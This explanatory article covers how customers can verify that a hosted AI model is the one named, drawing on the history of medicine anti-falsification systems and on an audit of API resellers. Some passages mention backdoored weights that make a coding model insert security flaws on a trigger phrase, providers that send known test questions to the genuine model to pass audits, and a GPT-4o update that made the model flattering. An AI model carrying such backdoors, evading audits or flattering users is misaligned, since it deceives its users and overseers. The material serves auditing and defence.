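# Verifying that a deployed AI model is the model it claims to be

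## What it means for a deployed model to be the one named

Verifying a deployed AI model means checking that the model behind a service is the one the service names. Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, and most people and companies use them over the internet. Users send a prompt to someone else's machines and receive an answer with a model name attached. They cannot see the machines or the model, so they have to take the seller's word for the name, and a single answer rarely contains enough evidence to show that the name is false.

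### The path of a request

Suppose a student asks a tutoring app to explain a proof. The app advertises Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta trained and whose weights anyone can download. The app's maker has no suitable hardware, so the app sends the question, with the text string "meta-llama/llama-3.3-70b-instruct", to OpenRouter, a router that sells access to hundreds of models through one endpoint (a network address that receives prompts and returns answers). Several hosts, companies that run models on their own machines, may offer this model. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the router picks among them by price, speed and reliability, and by default turns to a backup when its first choice is unavailable. The chosen host runs Meta's weights on the question, and the answer returns to the student by the same path, still under the name Llama 3.3 70B.

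The name can become false at every stage. The app may request a cheaper model while still displaying the name Llama, which makes it a wrapper, a product that presents another organisation's model as its own or as a different one. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways the router can cause a mismatch: it can select a model it should not have, rewrite the request before forwarding it, or misreport the answer on the way back. The host can load a smaller model or a compressed copy of the right one. Somebody may also have altered the weight file before the host downloaded it.

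Encryption does not close these gaps. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a router ends the client's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the next company, so it handles the text unencrypted. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays, resellers that forward requests to another company's service. They point out that the relay controls both the invoice and the model name in the reply, and that when several intermediaries handle a request, a faulty answer may not show which of them caused the fault. Even when every intermediary is honest, a request can pass through software the customer is never told about. *AEX* (2026) lists gateways, logging tools, and middleware that inserts default settings or policy text.

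### What produces an answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

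If token *i* has score *s<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*/*T*) over the whole vocabulary. The temperature, *T*, sets how random the choice of token is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1, a token with probability 0.2 comes up about once in five draws. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of these probabilities. For example, a token with probability 0.5 has a log probability of about −0.69.

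Much of the cost of running a model depends on numerical precision. Quantization means storing the weights, or computing with them, in fewer bits. Seventy billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a host that quantizes the model can serve it from fewer or cheaper chips, at some risk to quality.

| Part | What it does | Does the name usually fix it? |
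|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the score of every possible next token | Yes, if the name stands for one snapshot; no, if it is an alias |
| Numerical precision | Sets how finely the machine stores and computes numbers | Often not, for models that many hosts run |
| Serving software and hardware | Carry out the arithmetic and group customers' requests | No |
| System prompt | Puts hidden instructions ahead of the user's text | No |
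| Sampling settings | Set the temperature and cut off unlikely tokens | No |
| Reasoning budget | Limits how long the model works before it answers | No |

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) add document retrieval and misuse classifiers, and observe that a hosted service assembles its configuration only when a request arrives.

Developers differ in how much they promise. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to one fixed snapshot of the weights for each model identifier, but allows the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic to change. Developers promise less with an alias. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the model. An open-weight model's name refers to published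 weights, but each host chooses the precision at which it runs them. OpenRouter customers can filter hosts by quantization level, though the company's *provider routing* documentation lists "unknown" as one of the levels.

The settings that a model's name leaves open matter in practice. Anthropic changed two of them in Claude Code, its programming tool, in 2026, while the model names on users' screens stayed correct. In March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. In April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies, and tests later tied that line to a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes both changes and their effects, and reports that the company's direct endpoint was unaffected.

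### Why the same model can give different answers

Even with every part held fixed and the temperature set to 0, a model may not give the same answer twice. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. A machine that adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> gets 0, because it rounds the first sum to 10<sup>20</sup>. If it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

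Sources disagree about why the order of calculations changes from one run to the next. *Grounded Inference* (2026) attributes it to the timing of thousands of parallel calculations, which finish in an unpredictable sequence. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, had already tested this explanation and found it mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), gave results that were identical down to the last bit. The article traces the variation to batching. A server processes many customers' requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes, so the rounding in one customer's answer depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

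Most of these differences have no effect. But when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny error can reverse their order, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the rest of the text can diverge from there. Thinking Machines asked one of Alibaba's large Qwen models to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

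*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists further sources of harmless variation, including GPU type and software version. Mixture-of-experts models add another source. They send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and the choice can depend on what else is in the batch. Software can remove the variation on fixed hardware, but hosts use several kinds.

A check that required identical text would therefore flag honest hosts. Karvonen and colleagues instead measure a pool of configurations that count as honest and flag only what falls outside their range. However, for one Qwen model, harmless differences between two kinds of Nvidia GPU widened the range so much that a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to detect.

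*Grounded Inference* reports that changing only the serving software can shift one model's benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points on identical hardware. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) links uneven results from identical open-weight models at different hosts to differences in prompt templates, quantization and software. A poor score at one host is therefore weak evidence that the model is misnamed.

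### Substitution, degradation and tampering

Substitution means serving a different model from the one named. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of a host that sells Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights but runs the version with 70 billion. The host may do this to save on hardware and keep the price difference, or to move traffic to a less loaded model when demand is high. It can also substitute on only some requests. If it uses the genuine model with probability *p*, customers see the mixture *p*·*P*<sub>genuine</sub> + (1 − *p*)·*P*<sub>substitute</sub>, which becomes very hard to tell from the genuine model as *p* approaches 1. Customers then pay for ability they do not receive, researchers attribute their results to the wrong model, and the developer takes the blame for answers its model never gave. Yao and colleagues argue that reputation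 offers little protection, because a customer who gets a bad answer cannot tell whether a dishonest router switched models or a good model made an ordinary mistake.

Degradation means running the named model in a cheaper form. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to save money, including coarser precision, skipped layers, a shortened context and lower reasoning effort. The provider gains as it would from substituting another model, but degradation is harder to detect. The line between degradation and honest engineering is hard to draw, because a provider may quantize openly and a customer may prefer the lower price. *CertClaim* (2026) finds that existing audits either wrongly flag honest providers who made authorised changes or miss models derived from the one claimed.

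Similar harm can happen by accident. In August 2025 Anthropic misrouted some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. In a separate fault, parts of one calculation ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so they disagreed about which token was most probable and sometimes dropped it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* acknowledges that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting. If a developer with full access to its own servers took weeks to find such faults, a customer who sees only the answers is much less likely to find them.

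Tampering means changing a model's weights without the developer's consent while keeping its name. The motive can be something other than saving money. For example, an attacker might want a programming model to insert a security flaw whenever a certain phrase appears and behave normally otherwise. The host can be a victim along with its customers, because it may have downloaded and run a tampered file in good faith. Retraining an open-weight model is legitimate where the licence allows it, but it is wrong to pass the result off under the original name.

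All three failures undermine safety testing. An evaluator examines a model, sometimes before its release, and reports that it refuses certain dangerous requests. Regulators and customers then apply the finding to whatever model is served under that name. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the nine developers publish quantitative safety results, but none of the companies gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety documents. This does not show that any of them swapped a model.

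Ristea and Mavroudis stress that routine updates can change the model behind a name without any intent to deceive. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The name "GPT-4o" stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their results still held. OpenAI attaches a code called a system fingerprint to answers to mark the configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 readings of this code across six model names over two months, and found no endpoint stable enough for it to identify one configuration, even among the dated snapshots.

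### What a check needs

Network engineers worked on a general form of this problem before it arose for language models. In *RFC 9334*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out an architecture that lets one computer establish whether another is in its intended state. According to a related draft in the listing *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, the checking party needs fresh evidence from the machine and trusted reference values to compare it with. Applied to language models, this means the checking party needs a trustworthy reference, evidence from the endpoint, and a link between that evidence and the particular answer it received.

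For an open-weight model, the reference is the developer's published file. A hash, a short digest computed from a file, shows whether two copies match, because changing even one bit in 140 gigabytes changes the hash. A digital signature shows who vouches for the file. Meta, for instance, could sign the hash of its weights with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that Meta signed it and that nobody had changed the file since. Outsiders have no such file for a closed model, so *CertClaim* uses the developer's own endpoint as the reference. This can expose a dishonest reseller, but it relies on the developer being honest about which model the endpoint serves.

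The model name in the reply is weak evidence, because the seller writes it. Asking the model what it is is hardly better. Cai and colleagues gave three models from other developers a hidden instruction to call themselves Meta's LLaMA, and identification by name became much less accurate for all three. Without that instruction, the models could usually name their family and maker, but direct questions about their size or quantization produced reliable answers less than 5% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from statistics over many answers, log probabilities, statements signed by the hardware, or mathematical proofs of the computation. Most of these depend on the seller's cooperation. In March 2025, for example, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI's endpoint reported log probabilities for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic's reported none.

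Good evidence about an endpoint may not show which model produced a particular answer. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model, so it passes every audit while ordinary customers get the substitute. One remedy starts with a commitment, a published value that binds a provider to certain data without revealing them. In Song's design, the provider computes a single commitment from its weights, number formats and hidden prompts, and later proves that individual answers were produced with them. Each proof must also belong to the right request. Yao and colleagues have the client attach a fresh identifier to each request and accept only evidence tied to that identifier, which stops a router from reusing evidence from an earlier request that it served honestly.

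## How medicines are protected against falsification, and how the protection fails

Medicine regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A pharmacist who receives a sealed box of tablets cannot tell by looking whether they contain the drug on the label. Europe and the United States have each built a system of codes, seals and records to protect the supply chain, and laboratories test samples of the medicines themselves. Criminals have got past most of these safeguards, often by methods that would also work for a dishonest seller of AI models.

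### What counts as a falsified medicine

EU law defines a falsified medicine as one with a false representation of its identity, source or history. According to the European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024), identity includes the name, packaging, labelling and composition, while source includes the manufacturer, the country of origin and the company that holds the permission to sell the product. History includes the records of how the medicine reached the buyer, so a genuine tablet counts as falsified if somebody has forged those records. EU law treats counterfeiting separately, as the infringement of a trademark or other intellectual property.

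The World Health Organization's *Definitions of Substandard and Falsified (SF) Medical Products* also uses intent to distinguish substandard medicines from falsified ones. A substandard medicine is an authorised product that fails to meet its quality standards or specifications. A falsified medicine is one whose identity, composition or source has been deliberately or fraudulently misrepresented. Weak tablets that a factory makes by mistake are substandard, but they would be falsified if the factory knowingly sold them as full strength.

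These definitions fit AI models fairly well. Substitution gives the product a false identity, and so does tampering, because the altered weights still carry the name of a developer that never approved them. Whether degradation counts as substandard or falsified depends on intent. When Anthropic's servers accidentally mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic in 2025, the result resembled a substandard medicine. A host that advertises full precision and secretly cuts it to save money is closer to a falsifier. However, every authorised medicine has a written specification, whereas a model's name often doesn't specify the precision, so there may be no standard for the host to violate. A product can also have a false history, as when a reseller passes on answers from the genuine model but hides that it gained access without permission.

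### Codes and seals in Europe

Since February 2019, EU rules have required a unique code and a tamper-evident seal on packs of prescription medicine, with some exceptions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) lays down how the system works:

1. The manufacturer prints a two-dimensional barcode on each pack. The barcode contains a product code, a serial number, the batch number and the expiry date. Serial numbers follow randomisation rules, so a falsifier has a negligible chance of guessing a valid one. The manufacturer also fits a seal that shows whether anyone has opened the pack.
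2. Before releasing a batch for sale, the manufacturer uploads its codes to a database, as *Medicine Shortages* explains. The national databases are linked through a central hub.
3. Wholesalers scan the packs most at risk, such as returned ones and those bought from a company with no direct tie to the manufacturer. They do not have to scan packs that come straight from the manufacturer.
4. The pharmacist checks the seal, scans the code, compares it with the database and deactivates it as the patient receives the medicine. The scan also shows whether the pack has expired or is subject to a recall, and whether anyone has reported it stolen.

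Deactivating codes makes copying them risky. If a falsifier prints one valid code on a thousand boxes and every pharmacist scans, only the first box scanned with that code will pass. That box may be a fake, in which case the genuine pack will set off an alarm when it is scanned later.

The code and the seal are used to check the package, not the medicine inside. According to the regulation, a valid code shows that the pack comes from the legitimate manufacturer and an intact seal shows that nobody has opened it since, so the contents must be authentic. This reasoning depends on the quality of the seal, and the European Commission found in 2024 that the lack of precise design requirements can make seals less effective. An international standard for seals exists, but manufacturers do not have to follow it. The reasoning also assumes that the right medicine went into the pack at the factory.

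### Records that travel with the medicine in the United States

The European system checks a pack mainly at the two ends of the supply chain and does not track it in between. The American system tracks each pack from owner to owner. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act, which Congress passed in 2013, applies to manufacturers, repackagers, wholesalers and dispensers such as pharmacies. These companies may trade only with authorised partners, and packages must carry a product identifier. *A Refill on Relief*, an August 2026 note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes stricter requirements that took effect in November 2023, under which trading partners must exchange secure electronic data that allow each individual package to be traced.

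The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, has given companies extra time to comply. In August 2026 it extended an exemption for small pharmacies until 27 November 2027, 14 years after Congress adopted the law. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* limits the exemption to companies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. The agency is using the time to study whether these companies can afford the software and equipment and fit them into their work.

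Small pharmacies must still meet the older requirements. In April the FDA sent Pure Indulgence Aesthetics a warning letter, partly because the company could not show that it had dealt only with authorised partners.

### Genuine bottles with forged records

The American approach depends on accurate records. Gilead, a US company that makes HIV medicines, alleged that distributors had used forged supply-chain documents to sell pharmacies 85,247 bottles of its products over two years (Gilead, 2022). Many of the bottles had started out genuine. Suppliers bought them from patients, often people who were homeless or used drugs, and resold them with paperwork that hid their origin. These medicines would count as falsified under the EU definition because their history was misrepresented, even where the tablets were Gilead's own.

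Other bottles contained the wrong tablets. Gilead found that counterfeiters reused authentic bottles, often empty or nearly empty ones, Global News reported. According to court documents described in *Gilead takes legal fight to ‘kingpins’ of counterfeit HIV medicine* (Hargreaves, 2022), when laboratories found a different drug inside, it was most often quetiapine, an antipsychotic. One patient who unknowingly took it instead of the HIV medicine Biktarvy could not speak or walk afterwards.

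Several defendants denied knowingly selling counterfeits, according to *Gilead says ring of drug suppliers sold counterfeit HIV medication* (Axios). In October 2025 a jury convicted two of them, Patrick and Charles Boyd, owners of the Maryland wholesaler Safe Chain Solutions. A judge sentenced them to a total of 38 years in prison in March 2026. *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida) puts their purchases at more than 28,000 bottles and $92.8 million. The case is under appeal.

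Partnership for Safe Medicines' *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd* quotes messages from the trial that show how easily the records could be invented. In August 2020 Charles Boyd, a co-owner of Safe Chain, told a supplier what chain of custody the documents should show: manufacturer, authorised distributor, wholesaler, pharmacy. Two months later his co-owner Adam Brosius joked about some disputed records, "just fill in whatever info you want". The seller gave pharmacies a history that looked complete, much as an AI reseller gives its customers a model name. Gilead, which was better placed to judge, told Safe Chain's lawyers in April 2021 that, going by the documents, none of the Gilead medicines the company held were legitimate. A record is more useful when the buyer can check it with the company it names as the source.

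Pharmacies noticed problems that the documents concealed. They complained of dirty and tampered bottles, and at least a dozen times they reported bottles of HIV medication that contained other drugs, according to the prosecutors' earlier statement, *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*. The Boyds kept selling despite these complaints. This happened before the electronic requirements of November 2023, so the case does not show whether package-level tracing would have stopped them.

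Similar fraud has occurred in Europe. The European Commission describes a colon-cancer medicine that was stolen from hospitals, manipulated, and returned to the legal supply chain under false credentials. Both authorised and unauthorised wholesalers distributed it.

### Copied serial numbers

In October 2023, during a shortage of the diabetes medicine Ozempic, the EU's medicines agency (EMA) warned that falsified pens had reached wholesalers in the EU and the UK. The pens carried batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs. The British regulator, MHRA (2023), traced the pens at two UK wholesalers to legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany, and noted that the German packaging appeared authentic.

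Scanning exposed the fakes because the database listed their serial numbers as inactive. EMA found no evidence that legal pharmacies had dispensed any of the pens, and MHRA accounted for all of those in the UK. The system worked partly because of the codes the falsifiers chose. If they had copied codes from packs still waiting for sale, the first scan of each code at a pharmacy would have succeeded. A second deactivation of the same pack sets off an alarm, according to *securPharm* (2026) by the German pharmacists' association ABDA, but a patient might already have the fake by then.

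The pens had also passed through wholesalers that were supposed to stop them. German and Austrian authorities found that these wholesalers had not followed required procedures, including security measures.

### False alarms and skipped scans

A system that scans billions of packs produces a great many false alarms, even when its error rate is low. The European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO) is the non-profit body that runs the central hub. Queirós, in *EMVO and EMVS Update*, reports about 14 billion transactions a year and an alert rate of 0.08% in December 2025. Over a year, that rate would produce

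14,000,000,000 × 0.0008 = 11,200,000 alerts.

By comparison, the European Commission's 2024 report counts 11 cases of falsified medicines that EMA had confirmed since 2019.

These two figures are not exactly comparable. One pack can generate several transactions, and *European Medicines Verification Organisation* (Mjaanes, 2025) puts the number of packs at about 10 billion a year. Applying the same rate to packs gives 8 million alerts. The 11 cases cover about five years, and a single case can involve many packs. EMA's figure also leaves out medicines authorised by individual countries rather than centrally for the whole EU, and some falsifications may have escaped detection. These differences could change the ratio a great deal, but they are very unlikely to account for a gap of about a million to one, so nearly all of the alerts must be false.

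This happens whenever the target of a search is rare. Suppose one pack in a million is fake and every fake triggers an alert. A billion packs would then produce 1,000 true alerts. If 0.08% of genuine packs also triggered an alert, there would be about 800,000 false alerts. A pharmacist who saw an alert would have roughly a 1 in 800 chance of holding a fake. Audits of AI endpoints have the same problem if most sellers are honest.

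According to EMVO, the main causes of alerts are mistakes in the data that companies upload, faulty scanners and attempts to deactivate the same pack twice. Its target is an alert rate below 0.05%, but at 14 billion transactions a year, even a rate of 0.05% would mean 7 million alerts. To keep medicines available, EMVO promoted "stabilisation periods" during which pharmacists could dispense a pack that had raised an alert if they first inspected its packaging carefully. Six EU countries still allowed this in March 2024.

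Some pharmacists told the Commission's researchers that they did not deactivate packs when dispensing them because scanning set off too many alerts that might be false, which held up their work and annoyed patients. Hospital pharmacies said they handle so many packs that scanning each one takes too long. In September 2023, 26% of packs were not deactivated when dispensed; by December 2025 the share was about 10%, according to Queirós. A pharmacy that skips the scan misses a chance to catch a fake and leaves an active code in the database, which a falsifier can copy onto another pack.

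It is hard to say how much falsification the European system has prevented. The Commission concluded in 2024 that it could not fully assess the system because adoption was incomplete and national records were inconsistent, though it considers that the system raises costs for criminals and gives investigators useful data. Most known fakes turned up outside the legal supply chain, often on unauthorised websites, where no pharmacist scans the packs. Every national authority that answered the Commission's survey thought its legal supply chain had been safe before the rules existed.

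### Testing the contents

Laboratory testing is the only one of these safeguards that examines the medicine itself. In the Ozempic case, the barcode could show that something was wrong with the pack, but identifying the pen's contents took a chemical test. An official laboratory in Karlsruhe analysed suspect pens and found insulin glulisine, a fast-acting insulin, instead of semaglutide, Ozempic's active ingredient. EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches* (2023) warns that the falsified pens could cause dangerously low blood sugar and coma.

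A laboratory can still miss a fake if it measures the wrong property. Heparin is a blood thinner that manufacturers extract mainly from pig intestines. In late 2007, dialysis patients in the United States began to have allergic-type reactions after receiving it. Investigators found that the heparin contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a synthetic substance introduced during production in China. According to Pew's *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012), this substance cost nearly 100 times less to make than heparin, and standard tests did not detect it. USP, which sets quality standards for medicines in the United States, refers to reports of nearly 150 deaths among heparin patients, though such reports do not establish that the adulterant caused each death.

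Szajek, Chess and colleagues (2016) explain in *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* that the adulterant could pass the tests then in use, including the official potency test, which measured clotting. Codes and seals on the finished vials would not have helped, because the adulterant was already in the heparin when the vials were filled. An AI host that downloads tampered weights in good faith is in a similar position, because its own records and machines may be in perfect order.

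Within three months, USP and the FDA added two tests of the product's chemical identity. They later replaced the clotting test with one that measures heparin's effect on two specific clotting proteins. The revised standard combines independent methods that examine chemical structure, electrical charge, molecular size and anticoagulant activity. A cheap substance may imitate one of these properties, but imitating all of them at once is much harder. One method can detect the adulterant when it makes up only 0.1% of a sample. Szajek and colleagues credit the new tests with ending the spike in reported reactions.

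USP's expert panel also had to make the tests practical for factory technicians. One method, nuclear magnetic resonance, produces a spectrum that only highly trained specialists can interpret in full, so the panel reduced the task to finding five groups of signals and checking that certain other regions were empty. It validated this procedure on 31 heparin samples. Congress also gave the FDA wider powers to inspect manufacturing sites and production records, including those of foreign suppliers.

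### From medicines to models

Most of these safeguards have a counterpart for AI models, though some of the counterparts are still proposals.

| Medicine safeguard | Model counterpart | What the medicine safeguard can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unique code checked against a database | Hash of the weights compared with the developer's published value | A copied code that is still active |
| Tamper-evident seal | Developer's digital signature on the weight file | Anything added before packing |
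| Deactivation of each code after use | Fresh identifier for each request, so that nobody can reuse old evidence | Packs that nobody scans |
| Transaction records | Signed record of every company that handled a request | False entries by a dishonest seller |
| List of authorised distributors | List of the hosts and resellers that a developer permits | Purchases from sellers outside the list |
| Factory inspection | Hardware attestation, a statement signed by a processor about what it has loaded | Changes between inspections |
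| Laboratory test of a sample | Statistical test of an endpoint's answers | An adulterant that has the property under test |
| Several independent laboratory methods | Several tests that measure different aspects of a model's behaviour | Fakes outside the sample |

Duplicate serial numbers are a warning sign for medicines, but duplicate hashes are normal for model weights, which are easy to copy exactly. If two medicine packs have the same serial number, at least one is suspect, whereas two weight files with the same hash can both be genuine. Many hosts may legitimately hold the same file, so deactivating a hash after its first use would make no sense. Models are easier to check than medicines in one respect, because a hash directly verifies the contents of the file, while a barcode on a box can't verify the medicine inside. However, the hash doesn't show that the host is actually running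 the file.

A host can also switch from the genuine model to a cheaper one between two requests, without changing anything the customer can see. By contrast, a regulator who tests one bottle of medicine learns something about the rest of the batch, because the factory made the bottles together. When an endpoint passes a test, that is evidence only about the model it was serving at the time, so customers need either repeated tests or evidence tied to each answer.

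Finally, a host that recognises test questions can send only those to the genuine model. The heparin adulterant, in contrast, passed the standard tests but could not behave like heparin in the laboratory and like something else in a patient. Anyone who tests an endpoint from outside therefore has to make the test look like ordinary traffic, which a chemist testing a tablet does not have to do.

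## Wrappers, resellers and hosts that serve something else

Wrappers, unofficial resellers and hosts gain in different ways from serving something other than the model they name. A wrapper takes credit for a model it did not train. An unofficial reseller attracts customers by advertising a famous model at a low price, and can raise its profit by sending some requests to a cheaper model. A host may have the right weights but run them in a cheaper way. Researchers have measured resellers in the most detail, because they can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own endpoint.

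### Products that rename another company's model

Many companies openly build AI products on another company's model, but the maker of a wrapper hides whose model it uses. It can rename the model with a hidden instruction, as Cai and colleagues did in their tests, and filter the old name out of replies. Training a leading model costs many millions of dollars, while access to one costs a few dollars per million tokens. A company that passes off a rented model as its own can therefore win customers and investors without paying for the training.

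Reflection 70B is the best-known suspected case. In September 2024 the startup HyperWrite presented it as a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that outscored leading closed models. Independent testers could not reproduce the scores with the published weights. They got better results from a private endpoint, but users then noticed that its answers resembled those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that it omitted the word "Claude" when asked to write it. One of the developers later denied that the endpoint had served Claude, but outsiders could not check this because they had no access to the machines running it.

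People could detect the mismatch because anyone could run the published weights and compare the results. When a wrapper's maker publishes no weights, outsiders can only check the wrapper's answers for patterns typical of another model.

### How unofficial resale pays

People use unofficial resellers because official access is expensive or unavailable in their country. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real Money, Fake Models* that OpenAI's endpoint is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran. The customer changes one line of settings to replace the developer's endpoint with the reseller's, and keeps the official model name. The reseller then sends each request through its own account and passes back the answer, although developers' terms forbid customers to resell their access.

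The reseller's profit depends on how cheaply it gets its accounts. The identity-security company Okta investigated a service called Poison Claude, which sold access to Anthropic's models at 5–15% of the official price. According to its website, the service pooled accounts holding free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud business gives new customers, and sent each request through one of them. At 10% of the official price, customers pay $10 to use up $100 of credit, so the operator makes money if an account costs less than $10. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users. Another service, Ecomagent, claimed to use the larger credits that AI companies give to startups, which can reach $100,000 at Anthropic.

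Customers of such a service may well get the genuine model with a false account of where it came from, like the patients who received real Gilead tablets. But a reseller can also gain by changing the model it serves.

The arithmetic is simple. OpenAI's official price for GPT-5 was $10 per million output tokens. Suppose a reseller pays this in full, charges $8, and sends a share *p* of the traffic to GPT-5 and the rest to a model that costs it $0.50. Its profit per million tokens is

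8 − 10*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) dollars.

If the reseller forwards all its traffic to GPT-5, it loses $2. It breaks even when it forwards 79% and earns $2.75 when it forwards half. A reseller with free credit pays almost nothing for the genuine model, so it has little reason to replace it until the credit runs out or the developer closes the accounts. A very low price is therefore weak evidence of substitution.

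Okta warns that resellers can also sell the prompts they handle or use the answers to train a cheaper model.

### An audit of unofficial resellers

Zhang and colleagues at the German cybersecurity centre CISPA carried out the first systematic audit of these services, which they call shadow APIs. They began with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Of these, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of the projects called a language model over the internet. In 21 of the 92, the code kept an official model name but sent the requests to an unofficial address. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for those addresses, collected new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated the search until they found no more.

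The researchers ended with 17 services, which appeared in 187 research papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of these papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and 11 relied mainly on the same family of open-source software for pooling and redistributing access. Four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

The audit covered three popular services, labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. They sent the same questions to the official endpoints and averaged three runs. They tested all eight models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. They also gave three of the models medical and legal tests and two collections of harmful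 requests.

The largest accuracy gap was 47.21 percentage points (printed in the paper as 47.21%). On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google and an average of 36.95% through the three resellers. On AIME, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower through service A, or 12 of the 30 problems. Service E trailed the official endpoints by an average of only 2.64 points on the two science and mathematics tests.

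Testing Gemini 2.5 Flash through the resellers also made it look safer than it was. Using one technique for getting around the model's refusals, the researchers measured a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers.

The researchers used LLMmap to identify the models. This tool compares an endpoint's answers to chosen questions with stored profiles of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83%, matched a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the right model but differed from it by an unusually large amount.

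| Model advertised | Reseller | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o, a larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model |
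| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324, an older version |

LLMmap's errors cannot explain so many mismatches. In a test with known models, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest runs, a rate that would produce fewer than one false mismatch among 24 endpoints. A separate test that compares whole distributions of answers found differences in 40 of 66 comparisons.

However, the 45.83% is not a rate of fraud. A reseller gains nothing obvious by serving GPT-5 to customers who asked for GPT-5-mini. The two DeepSeek-Reasoner failures are closer to degradation than to substitution. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner have been the same model since August 2025, with thinking mode off for Chat and on for Reasoner. A reseller could therefore cause this mismatch by mishandling one setting. DeepSeek also changed the official version behind both names three times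 between September and December 2025.

LLMmap's identification of the two supposed GPT-5 endpoints as GLM-4-9B is also doubtful. They scored only 2.22 to 7.78 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, and a model with nine billion weights would probably score much lower. The endpoints may have served another strong model that was missing from LLMmap's list, in which case the tool would have returned the nearest profile it had.

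Endpoints could also pass the identity check and still give poor answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, even when its medical score collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers disabled or sharply reduced its thinking to save money. All three gave answers consistent with Google's on 49.57% to 49.65% of the medical questions. Such similar figures suggest a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or a setting that their software handled in the same way, but the audit could not determine which.

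Paying more did not protect customers. Service A charged the full official price for its supposed GPT-5 and about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict the loss of accuracy, although a sample this small could miss a moderate effect. Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal a substitution either. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini at service H, scored 42.93% on GPQA when the researchers tested it directly, against 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini. The difference was clear only on AIME, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

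### Relays, tool permissions and inflated bills

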